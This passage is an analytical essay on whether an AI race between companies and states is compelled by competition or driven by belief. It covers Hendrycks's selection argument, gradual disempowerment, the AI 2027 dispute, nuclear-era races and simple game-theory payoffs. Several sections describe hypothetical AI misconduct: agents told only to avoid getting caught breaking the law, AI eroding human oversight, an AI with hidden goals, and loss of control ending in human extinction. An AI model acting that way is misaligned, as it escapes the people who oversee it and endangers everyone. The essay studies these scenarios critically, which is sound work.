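Dafoe thinks competition often works through this kind of anticipation. He borrows the idea of vicarious selection from a historian of aviation, who pointed out that engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building and crashing one plane after another. Governments likewise imagine losing a war and adapt before anyone attacks. This helps answer the objection that wars are rare, but it also makes belief part of the explanation again. Dafoe grants that one could equally say that an ideology of capitalism or military greatness drives the behaviour. A wind tunnel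 is useful because engineers can compare its results with real flights. No country has yet lost a war to superintelligence, so a government that imagines losing one has much less to check its fears against.

Dafoe also concedes that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, but says it still influences domestic politics, where the claim that a country risks losing its position to an adversary can be "very motivating for internal reform". This is consistent with Bareis and Katzenbach's argument.

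Some of his evidence can be read in a similar way. He cites Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip, as a pattern too regular to be the sum of individual choices. But chip companies spent decades planning their products around Moore's law, and sociologists often use it as an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

### Selection among AI systems

In Dafoe's argument, the competitors are whole societies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same reasoning to AI systems. He uses three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, none of which requires genes: individuals must differ from one another, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Companies build different AI systems and adapt old ones to make new ones, and customers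 adopt some more than others, so Hendrycks concludes that selection will apply.

He tells a story, which he labels hypothetical, about what it would favour. Companies give AI agents goals and limits. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, and a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it tends to do better, and other companies copy it. Meanwhile, the people who check the agents' work go for months without finding a mistake, and managers remove them to save money. Eventually AI agents control bank accounts and hire staff, and companies that resist these changes lose out to companies that don't.

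Hendrycks calls the traits that win "selfish", meaning only that they help an AI to spread in ways that disadvantage people, whether or not the AI intends this. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of an AI that helps people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand. This counts as selfish because it reduces human control.

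War would increase the pressure. Hendrycks imagines commanders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons, and a 100 per cent chance of losing the war without them. They might rationally take the risk, even if losing control could mean the end of humanity. This conclusion depends heavily on his numbers, because commanders who thought they had a fair chance of winning or negotiating without the weapons would face a much harder decision.

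Hendrycks compares two chess programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play in the 2010s by a method whose workings are much harder to follow, and it could also learn other games. Engineers did give up transparency for performance, but they would have had good reason to prefer the more capable program even without a competitor. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much competition contributed to that choice.

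Hendrycks sometimes claims more than his argument supports. He writes that natural selection is "assured given basic conditions", which leaves only its intensity in question. Elsewhere he says that it "may be a dominant force" in AI development. He ends by urging companies and countries to remove the competitive pressure altogether, which he thinks is possible but would take unprecedented cooperation. So he regards a bad outcome as likely if competition continues, but he doesn't claim that competition has to continue.

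### Firms and states that keep people in charge

A company can come under this pressure even if no AI rebels and nobody mentions a race. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because institutions need them. In the United States, workers' pay amounts to about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending to about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. States that live on oil money need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

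If AI systems do the work, this need disappears. Companies would adopt them because they decide faster, work without rest, and are easy to copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would have to wait for its people while its competitors went ahead. States face the same difficulty if they rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others, who wrote in 2024 that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory".

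They make this claim more strongly in their summary than in the body of the paper. In the summary, they predict that people who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". In the body, they write that firms keeping strict oversight would "likely" be at a disadvantage, "potentially" to the point of becoming uncompetitive, and that states "might" be at a disadvantage too. The weaker wording is easier to defend, since they don't estimate how large the disadvantage would be. Its size depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and who bears the losses. A bank that lets an AI approve loans in seconds gains nothing if the loans go bad, and a slower competitor may outlast it.

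Another objection concerns the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in several accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. AI's recent progress makes the assumption easier to accept than it was in early 2025. But progress continues partly because nobody has stopped it, and whether anyone could is disputed, so someone arguing that competition leaves people no choice can't simply assume that progress will continue.

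Kulveit and colleagues also describe a mechanism, anticipatory disinvestment, that supports the other side of the debate. Once companies and workers expect AI to take over some kind of work, they have less reason to pay for training people to do it. Fewer people then learn the skill, and the companies need AI more than they would have otherwise. This resembles Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy, because the expectation helps to bring about the dependence, even though the companies that act on it are responding sensibly to the market.

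### States with nobody above them

A company that feels forced to cut corners can ask its government to stop everyone else from doing so. States have no government above them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy. Realists argue that anarchy makes states compete for power even if none of them is aggressive, because no state can be sure what others will do or whether anyone will come to its aid.

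Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply this to AI. They think AI could become the source of economic competitiveness, by automating labour, and a means of dominating rivals by force. In their view, no state that cares about its safety could leave such a technology to others. They write that the competition arises from necessity, "not from a desire for dominance". One of them, Alexandr Wang, also told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war.

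The White House's Action Plan fits this badly, since it names "global dominance" as the goal. Some realists would answer that dominance is the safest position a state can have, so a frightened state will seek it. That may be so, but then the theory covers both the state that wants enough power to be safe and the state that wants all of it. It gives a reason to expect that Washington and Beijing will care about AI, but it doesn't predict how fast they will develop it or which safeguards they will give up.

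In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue for a more flexible version, in which states adopt new technology to avoid attack or coercion, and the level of competition between states affects how willing leaders are to speed its adoption. This supports the claim that rivalry creates pressure from outside. But if that pressure varies, and works by changing what leaders are willing to do, they still have some choice. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war* (2019) warns that military historians can fall into determinism without saying so, so historical examples also need care. After a war it is easy to conclude that the winner's weapons decided the outcome and that everyone had to have them.

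Someone can accept the realist picture without concluding that states should race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept much of it. They think states that don't give priority to power are likely to lose influence to those that do. They note that AI is harder to count than missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead, and that states have gone to war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage. Yet they advise the United States to work on safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. One reason is that both sides could lose to a superintelligence that escaped human control, and a state that wants above all to survive has no reason to enter a race that makes its survival less likely.

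### A lead as room for safety

Another response to that danger is to get far enough ahead to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness*. Rendall and colleagues cite him among the writers who think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. He also argued that safety would be hardest to manage in a close race, because a country only months ahead would be tempted to carry on with a dangerous system that a country years ahead would have time to stop and fix. If he is right, Americans who worry about safety should want a large American lead.

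Aschenbrenner's argument gives cautious people a reason to hurry, because a leader that is far enough ahead can decide to slow down. This assumes that competition stops compelling the leader once its lead is large enough. If rivalry really left no choice, the leader would use its lead to get further ahead. Someone also has to recognise when the lead is large enough and act on it, which may be hard for politicians who have spent years telling voters that whoever wins AI wins everything.

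The lead also has to last. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and DeepSeek needed only four months to follow OpenAI's first reasoning model with its own. A long lead has dangers too, because a rival that expected to fall permanently behind might try to sabotage the leader's programme or attack its data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless, but they are less sure it would hold back if the other side's AI were plainly improving itself at great speed.

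### How much selection a few competitors can do

Selection works well on bacteria, because there are millions of them, most of them die, and a new generation soon arrives. A contest between two states or five AI companies has little of this. Hendrycks could reply that Lewontin's conditions don't mention numbers. He appeals to the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s. It describes how the average of a trait changes from one period to the next in a population of any size:

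w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the share of important decisions that a company leaves to people, and w is the factor by which the company grows. Bars mark averages, and Δ marks a change. The first term on the right measures whether companies that keep people in charge grow faster or slower than the others. The second term measures how much companies change their own practice.

Two imaginary companies start at equal size. People make 80 per cent of the important decisions at the first and 40 per cent at the second. Over a year the first grows by 10 per cent and the second by 30 per cent, so people's average share of decisions, weighted by company size, falls from 60 per cent to just over 58 per cent. If the first company's managers also get scared and cut people's share of decisions there from 80 to 60 per cent, the average falls to about 49 per cent.

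In this example, a large gap in growth has much less effect in a year than one nervous management team. Competition may well have made the managers nervous, but a consultant's report or a rival's boast could have done so too, and the equation doesn't show which did. It also doesn't show what selection favours. If customers trusted the more careful company and it grew faster, the same equation would show human control increasing. Hendrycks is right that selection follows once his conditions hold, but finding out whether it works against human control requires evidence about what customers, insurers and generals reward.

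Elimination is also rarer than the theory suggests. One of Hendrycks's examples of selection outside biology is Internet Explorer, a once dominant web browser that people abandoned for Google's Chrome. Microsoft, which made Internet Explorer, survived and built a new browser on the same technology as Chrome. States are even harder to eliminate, particularly if they have nuclear weapons. And with only five companies, a lawsuit or a bad chief executive may matter more than any advantage from handing decisions to AI.

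The AI systems themselves are better candidates. There are many of them, developers discard the ones that disappoint, and Hendrycks thinks future systems could copy and alter their own code, adapting within hours as much as a species does over hundreds of thousands of years. But people choose which systems to keep, so for now the process is closer to dog breeding than to evolution in the wild, and the outcome depends on what developers want. Hendrycks says selection would largely stop if a single well-meaning laboratory got so far ahead, and sold its AI so cheaply, that nobody bothered to compete. Its researchers' intentions would then shape almost every advanced system. He considers this highly improbable, though it is roughly what Aschenbrenner hoped a large lead would make possible.

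Two rivals can put each other under great pressure without any selection, through what each expects the other to do. Game theory studies this kind of pressure. Because beliefs are part of the mechanism, it makes no sense to say that competition compels the rivals regardless of what anyone thinks.

### Who decides what competes well

Constructivists reply more broadly that what competes well depends on rules people write. In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg studies specific designs together with the public controversies they provoke. A design succeeds under particular laws, prices and public attitudes, and people can change all three.

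Hendrycks himself gives a good example. American aircraft makers need the Federal Aviation Administration's approval before a new design enters service, and deaths in American commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent over two decades. Aircraft makers compete fiercely, but the rules are meant to stop them from winning by skipping safety checks.

Determinists answer that the people who write the rules are competing as well. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. The more a rule costs, the more a company gains by getting round it. Volkswagen, a case Hendrycks mentions, installed software that made its cars run more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road. Countries face the same temptation. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the careful ones give up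 the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those whose people have the least say. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps whose success depends on international coordination.

Competition among rule-writers weakens and delays rules, but it doesn't make them impossible. Even in these examples, the tobacco companies delayed restrictions on smoking without preventing them, and regulators caught Volkswagen. Weaker and later rules are still a serious problem if AI changes faster than cigarettes did.

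The determinist case also has a different weakness for companies than for states. Selection can act on companies because they fail and new ones replace them, but a government can change which behavior is profitable. States have no government above them, but selection acts on them less because there are few of them and they seldom disappear. States have also agreed on some rules, and Hendrycks credits cooperation on nuclear weapons with stopping several countries from building them.

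People are unlikely to attempt such agreements if they think the outcome is already settled. For this reason, Dotson (2015) treats belief in technological determinism as a barrier to democratic control of technology. Dafoe answers the complaint that talk of AGI as inevitable deprives citizens of agency by saying that a naive view of what is possible doesn't help them either. He argues that people who want to shape history should put their effort where its effects will last and avoid places where the system will offset it.

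His career suggests he thinks competition leaves people considerable room to shape the outcome. He joined DeepMind to advise its leaders because he believes that a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals at pivotal moments. He regards the development of AGI as probably the most important such moment in history.

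## How AI-risk writers answer the charge of feeding the race

Many people who warn that competition over AI is dangerous also believe the prize could be enormous. Critics think this combination feeds the race. Some say AI-risk writers supplied the ideas that make racing look rational, and others say these writers' vivid scenarios help bring about the events they depict.

The case for hurrying relies largely on three ideas: short timelines, sudden takeoff and decisive strategic advantage. If AGI is only a few years away, today's officials will have to deal with it. If AI improves itself very quickly, a country that is six months behind may face systems far beyond its own. And if the leader can use that gap to dominate everyone else, the loser gets no second chance. If any of these ideas is wrong, the case is much weaker. A country that expected slow progress, for example, could let others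 go first and copy what worked.

AI-risk writers did develop these ideas, mostly to explain what could go wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote at length about takeoff speeds and decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told its critics that it expects even a small lead in time to become a big gap in capabilities. An official who believed this would have good reason to worry about being a few months behind China.

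It is harder to show that officials got their ideas from these writers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues cite this as a sign that the race narrative has taken hold. But the commissioners could have gotten the idea from companies that wanted government support.

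The evidence about the companies themselves is better. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. His email is an example of competitive compulsion. Altman, Musk and others acted on this reasoning by founding OpenAI that December, which added a competitor to the race.

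In 2023 Altman also wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic AI-risk writers. Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI and with a part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but DeepMind's founders did meet Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute organised.

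In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, the political scientist Lindsay (2025) adds that frightening stories have commercial uses. Defence contractors can sell weapons by warning that China could win the race for superintelligence, and AI companies can ask for safety rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet. Lindsay also thinks that AGI will almost certainly never appear, but the point about incentives doesn't depend on that. Nor does it settle whether the stories are true, since a contractor can profit from a real threat as well as an imaginary one.

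### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI over safety concerns, and the blogger Scott Alexander did much of the writing. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research while China tries to catch up, partly by stealing one of its models. In mid-2027 the staff find inconclusive signs that their AI has goals of its own, and an oversight committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company carries on because of the race, and superintelligent AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other the company spends a couple of extra months making the AI safe, and the United States wins.

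Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, Saffron Huang, who studies the effects of AI on society at Anthropic, objected that its authors say they don't want this future but that their actions "make it more likely to come to pass". *Hyperstition*, an essay about the dispute that quotes her, takes its title from a word for talking something into existence. The notes to a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Nathan Goes to China #3*, use the word as a verb, listing *AI 2027* and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as scenarios that "hyperstition the race".

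Huang explained her objection in a recorded conversation, Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*. She said the scenario's writers advertise their forecasting record and tell a smooth story, so readers new to the subject may think events could hardly go any other way. Readers who want to change the outcome can't easily tell which decisions matter. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the scenario discouraging. She also described how a prediction's popularity might make it come true. Investors hear excited talk about a product and put money into it, which helps it beat its competitors.

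This mechanism fits some parts of the scenario better than others. Excited talk could bring in money, make officials hurry and persuade a rival to steal a model, but it is much less clear how such talk could cause an AI to develop hidden goals during training. *Hyperstition* raises the possibility that AI systems learn from what people write, including stories about AI that turns on its makers. But the essay also expresses doubt that people could talk a superintelligence into behaving well.

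AI 2027 addresses the charge in advance. A footnote says that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that its authors "emphatically are not doing this". That answers an accusation of bad faith, but a prophecy can fulfil itself without anyone intending it to, as it did when the depositors in Merton's example ruined their bank.

Kokotajlo also answered Huang directly, and Reboot published her summary of his reply. He didn't expect the scenario to influence events much. He said his team would later publish a positive vision and policy proposals, which would make more sense to people who understood where things were heading by default. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence.

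The first of these answers has become less convincing. The AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to its website within weeks, and Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. Kokotajlo's modesty is also hard to reconcile with his wish for a broad public conversation, because a scenario that influenced nobody would not start one.

His argument for openness is better. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that many researchers inside and outside the companies really expect AI to automate AI research and lead to an arms race with China, and that the world should know this. If the companies were planning on it anyway, silence from outsiders would mainly have kept the public from objecting.

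Vance's reaction is the best available evidence of how the scenario affected a powerful reader. In a May 2025 interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China would keep going during an American pause and that Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese-controlled AI.

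The blogger SE Gyges concludes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* that the scenario failed with its most important reader, Vice President Vance, because people took it as a cautionary tale about competing with China. Another reader replied that it was remarkable to hear a vice president discuss a pause at all, and that Washington had wanted to beat China at every new technology for a decade. Vance's record supports the second point. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, he told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. So *AI 2027* can't have given him his belief in a race. It may have strengthened that belief or added a worry about losing control, but one interview isn't enough to tell which.

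SE Gyges objects more specifically that Chinese AI is always unsafe in the story and only American AI has a chance of being safe, so keeping AI under control and beating China become the same goal. Even in the happy ending, the United States slows down briefly and still wins.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario AI 2027, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that he didn't want China to get superintelligence first and that the United States couldn't simply slow down alone, but that an all-out race would lead people to lose control of their AI. He called the scenario an "epistemic project" and said he was saving his policy opinions for later work.

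That work arrived about fifteen months later as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario in which the United States and China strike a verified deal to ban intelligence explosions, the rapid AI self-improvement that *AI 2027* depicts. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work. According to a Lawfare podcast, the two countries would also be very open with each other about their research, to keep either from racing. This answers much of Huang's complaint that the forecast offered no way out. But she had also asked why the team couldn't publish the forecast and the remedy together, and by the time the plan appeared in July 2026, people had had more than a year to draw conclusions from the forecast alone.

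### Warnings that came early

Some AI-risk writers answer that they criticised race talk before most of their critics did. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Cambridge University on the future of AI and threats to human survival, presented *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in early 2018, three years before Bareis and Katzenbach published their study of national strategies.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race. Race talk can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes careful discussion and cooperation harder and may set off a real race. If a race does happen, it can do harm whoever wins, because competitors neglect safety and may end up in conflict. They also warned that winning could give one group far too much power. They wanted people to describe AI as a shared project for the common good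 rather than a race.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper shows that someone can take advanced AI very seriously without promoting a race, and that the constructivist argument had supporters among AI-risk writers from early on. It is weaker evidence about other AI-risk writers. Aschenbrenner urged the United States to compete fiercely six years later, and the paper doesn't clear him of the charge of feeding the race.

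People can also warn about a race and then join it. The notes to the Cognitive Revolution episode quote Dario Amodei saying in 2017 that "technology races can raise the risk of safety catastrophes". In 2021 he and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, which now competes to build the most capable models. He might reply that the race would have happened anyway and that a careful competitor improves it. Altman made a similar case for OpenAI in his email about Google.

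### Whether hurrying helps the one who hurries

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, questioned the reasoning behind the race in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, which Time published in May 2023. In an ordinary arms race, one side can at least in theory get ahead and win, but Grace argued that the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. She compared the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person thinks somebody else is about to run, so they run first and may break the ice under everyone.

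Whether it makes sense to race depends on details that the phrase "arms race" leaves out. Grace mentions how much safer a slower pace would be, how much one party's precautions protect the others, how bad it would be to come second, and whether racing makes others speed up. She allows that companies and countries may be hurrying, but argues that this alone doesn't give anyone a reason to hurry. She therefore rejects the race narrative's claim that nobody can drop out.

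Her picture works less well if people disagree about how thick the ice is, because someone who thinks it is a metre thick has every reason to run. Rendall and colleagues discuss this problem as the "unilateralist's curse". If several countries each judge for themselves whether a system is safe, the most optimistic one goes ahead, and its judgement is quite likely to be wrong. Convincing most of them of the danger may therefore not be enough.

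Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more ambitious argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (winter 2024–25). They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage and that governments know this. Any government that saw a rival getting close would then have a strong reason to stop it by sabotage or war. Haste would also make people more likely to lose control of the technology. And if the United States did win, whoever controlled the superintelligence could use it against American democracy, which is part of what advocates of racing want to protect.

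In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of such a race would dominate everyone else. They think that racing would be less beneficial and more dangerous than its supporters expect, and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

The two papers put advocates of racing in a difficult position, because a larger prize gives a rival more reason to attack before losing it, while a smaller one gives less reason to take risks for it. An advocate could reply that the prize may be large without the rival noticing in time. Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this some support. They think policymakers who have never seen superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely. But a government that races publicly,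 as the American one does, can't count on its rival not noticing.

Rendall, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out three dangers of a race. First, at most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. Second, a race could lead to war, for instance by speeding up the automation of military decisions or by making it harder to contain a crisis over Taiwan, where many of the most advanced chips are made. Third, people could lose control of AI altogether. Racing would leave less time for safety research, make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together, and encourage secrecy, so outsiders would know less about the risks.

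They also question Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead to work on safety, which assumes that Washington could intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. Kokotajlo once believed in a similar plan for companies, but he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had become disillusioned and that a company with a lead of three to six months would probably just carry on.

Their alternative begins with a step a country could take alone, which is to share what it learns about keeping AI under control. Each government has a reason to do this, because none gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which are locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably may also make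 it more useful to the rival's army, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful.

The worse it would be to lose to the rival, the less the danger of losing control counts against racing. In a hypothetical case, racing gives a 30 per cent chance that people lose control of AI, a 49 per cent chance that the United States wins and a 21 per cent chance that China does. If the United States holds back, the chances are 10, 36 and 54 per cent. An official who thinks a Chinese victory is as bad as extinction will consider only the chance of an American victory, and will choose to race because 49 per cent is higher than 36. An official who thinks a Chinese victory is half as good as an American one, and extinction is worth nothing, will prefer to hold back. Holding back scores 63 (36 plus half of 54), and racing scores 59.5 (49 plus half of 21).

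These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Someone who expects to be enslaved after a Chinese victory, as Vance feared, may accept a large risk of catastrophe to prevent that victory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see the danger of such reasoning and compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Writers who argue that racing defeats its own purpose therefore have to persuade people about China as well as about AI. Showing that superintelligence is dangerous may not be enough, particularly if readers keep hearing that defeat would be the end of everything.

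### Rivals who had stopped running

Haydn Belfield, then a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that well-meaning and brilliant people had twice pushed the United States into a sprint against a totalitarian rival that wasn't sprinting. By a sprint he meant an exceptionally expensive effort, such as one costing about 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year.

The first case is the atomic bomb. Early in 1939 the physicist Leo Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues abroad to keep their results on nuclear fission secret, but a French team published anyway. That August he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Roosevelt did not approve serious funding until October 1941.

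Belfield writes that the Nazis decided against a Manhattan Project in 1942. Histories of the German programme broadly support him, though they describe it as less of a single decision. Early that year the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. In June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met the physicist Werner Heisenberg and left the work at a modest scale. The American army took over the Manhattan Project that same summer, so the United States began its all-out effort at about the time Germany gave up.

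Szilárd's warning was reasonable even though the fear behind it turned out to be wrong. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had some of the world's best physicists, and its government began a uranium project in 1939. Like a depositor who hears that the bank may fail, Szilárd had to decide whether to act before he could know if the danger was real. If it was, doing nothing could have led to a Nazi bomb.

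Later events are harder to defend. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from having a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had joined only because he feared a German weapon, left Los Alamos soon afterwards. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb against Japan nine months after the discovery.

By then another race had begun. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies supplied better evidence, and Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority after Hiroshima. The programme the Americans built because of their belief about Germany had helped to bring the Soviet Union into a race. But the belief wasn't a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, because it didn't make Germany race.

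The missile gap is a clearer case of mistaken belief. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s, later recalled that experts there thought they "were again in a desperate race" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

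According to Belfield, the Soviet leadership had decided in 1958 against a large build-up. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown American officials that the Soviet Union had very few missiles. Ellsberg put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. The Kennedy administration nevertheless deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union built a large missile force later in the decade, though historians disagree about how much of that was a response to the American deployment.

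Khrushchev's boasts complicate the idea that people create races by talking about their own side's fears. He exaggerated his missile force to gain respect and save money on real missiles, and this helped persuade the Americans to build more of their own. The American buildup had other causes too, including military services and contractors that wanted the missiles.

Two cases can't show how often such mistakes happen, especially since Belfield chose them as cautionary tales. The *Bulletin* article accepts that not all sprints are mistaken. The hydrogen bomb is a counterexample. Soviet physicists were already working on one when President Truman approved the American programme in January 1950, and Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness.

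Belfield's history therefore supports a more limited reply than AI-risk writers might want. It shows that governments should find out what a feared rival is doing, and keep checking after they have started racing themselves, because by then many people have reasons to continue. It doesn't show that a feared rival usually isn't racing.

### When a warning works as an advertisement

AI-risk writers can also say that nobody can organise against a pressure without describing it. They want their forecasts to be what Merton called suicidal prophecies, predictions that fail because people act on them. A doctor who predicts a heart attack similarly hopes that the patient will change habits and avoid it.

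But a patient usually has no rival who benefits from the change. People who hear a warning about competition can respond by cooperating or by competing harder, and the writer doesn't control which they do. So it matters who hears the warning, what the writer asks them to do, and whether the warning includes an alternative to hurrying.

Einstein signed two famous warnings about nuclear weapons that differ in all these ways. The 1939 letter went only to the US president. In it, Einstein asked for uranium, money and closer contact with physicists, and suggested no way to stop a German bomb except to work on an American one. In 1955 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell addressed a manifesto to governments and the public on both sides of the Cold War, asking them to settle disputes without war. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists met from 1957. Historians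 give these meetings some credit for the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The manifesto didn't end the arms race, but it would have been hard to use as an argument for building more bombs. In 1939, however, a treaty with the German government was not a realistic alternative.

Aschenbrenner's essays resemble the earlier letter in asking the United States to compete. *AI 2027* is harder to classify. It is written for a general audience, makes no specific request, and describes a way out in which a close committee vote is followed by an American victory. A reader who already wanted to beat China could finish it without changing their mind. *AI 2040* asks for an agreement, so it is harder to mistake for a call to race.

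Opponents of racing also risk encouraging it. Rendall and colleagues urge restraint, but they also quote the view that a superintelligence would have powers "that humans have traditionally ascribed to gods and God". A defence official could remember that claim and forget the call for restraint. But leaving the claim out would be dishonest if the writers believe it, and their case for caution depends partly on how powerful the technology could be.

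AI-risk writers can choose how closely to tie their warnings to a remedy. In the Reboot conversation, Huang's interviewer suggested that *AI 2027* should have marked each turning point and described the policy that would have changed it. That would have made it harder to repeat the warning without the remedy. Vance, however, worried that China would keep going while the United States paused. To answer him, a writer has to explain how each country could tell that the other had stopped, and why it would then prefer to stop as well.

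## When belief in a race is enough to start one

Vance's worry about an American pause rested on a guess about China. Such a guess can cause a race only if a government would hold back when it was sure its rival would too. In that case, fear of the rival makes it race, and people who spread that fear help start the race. A government that would race even against a restrained rival would do so whatever it guessed.

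Game theorists call a situation a stag hunt when each side would hold back if the other did. The name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave and catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he fears that the others will. A government that would race whatever its rival did is in a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep quiet than if they both betray.

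### Expecting the rival to race

Suppose two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to race or hold back. Each country's payoff is how good it considers the outcome. If both hold back, each gets 4. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend more and take more risks without gaining a lead. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Suppose one country thinks its rival will race with probability p. For that country, holding back is worth 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p, and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p. Holding back is better only if p is below 1/3.

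A government that puts p at 0.2 will hold back, because it expects 3.2 from restraint and 2.8 from racing. If speeches and briefings raise its estimate to 0.4, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though neither the technology nor the rival has changed. If the rival reasons the same way, it races too. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Biggs's sense, provided that neither side notices its own part in causing the race.

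A race can start even if the rival doesn't believe in it. Chinese officials might think Washington's talk of a race is nonsense but see that American officials believe it. They would then have good reason to expect the Americans to race, and so good reason to race themselves.

Suppose that racing against a restrained rival is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5 − 3p, which is always more than the 4 − 4p from restraint.

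| Estimated chance that the rival races | Holding back | Racing, if overtaking a restrained rival is worth 3 | Racing, if it is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the government's belief about its rival no longer affects its choice. Convincing the government that its rival is peaceful wouldn't help, because it would rather overtake a peaceful rival than hold back too. "Competitive compulsion" describes this game well, even without the longer argument that selection eliminates whoever holds back.

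Neither game describes people who would rather see everyone develop AI quickly than see everyone wait. They have a reason to hurry even without a rival. Marc Andreessen, who wrote that slowing AI leads to deaths, is presumably one of them. In the example, he would value mutual racing at more than 4.
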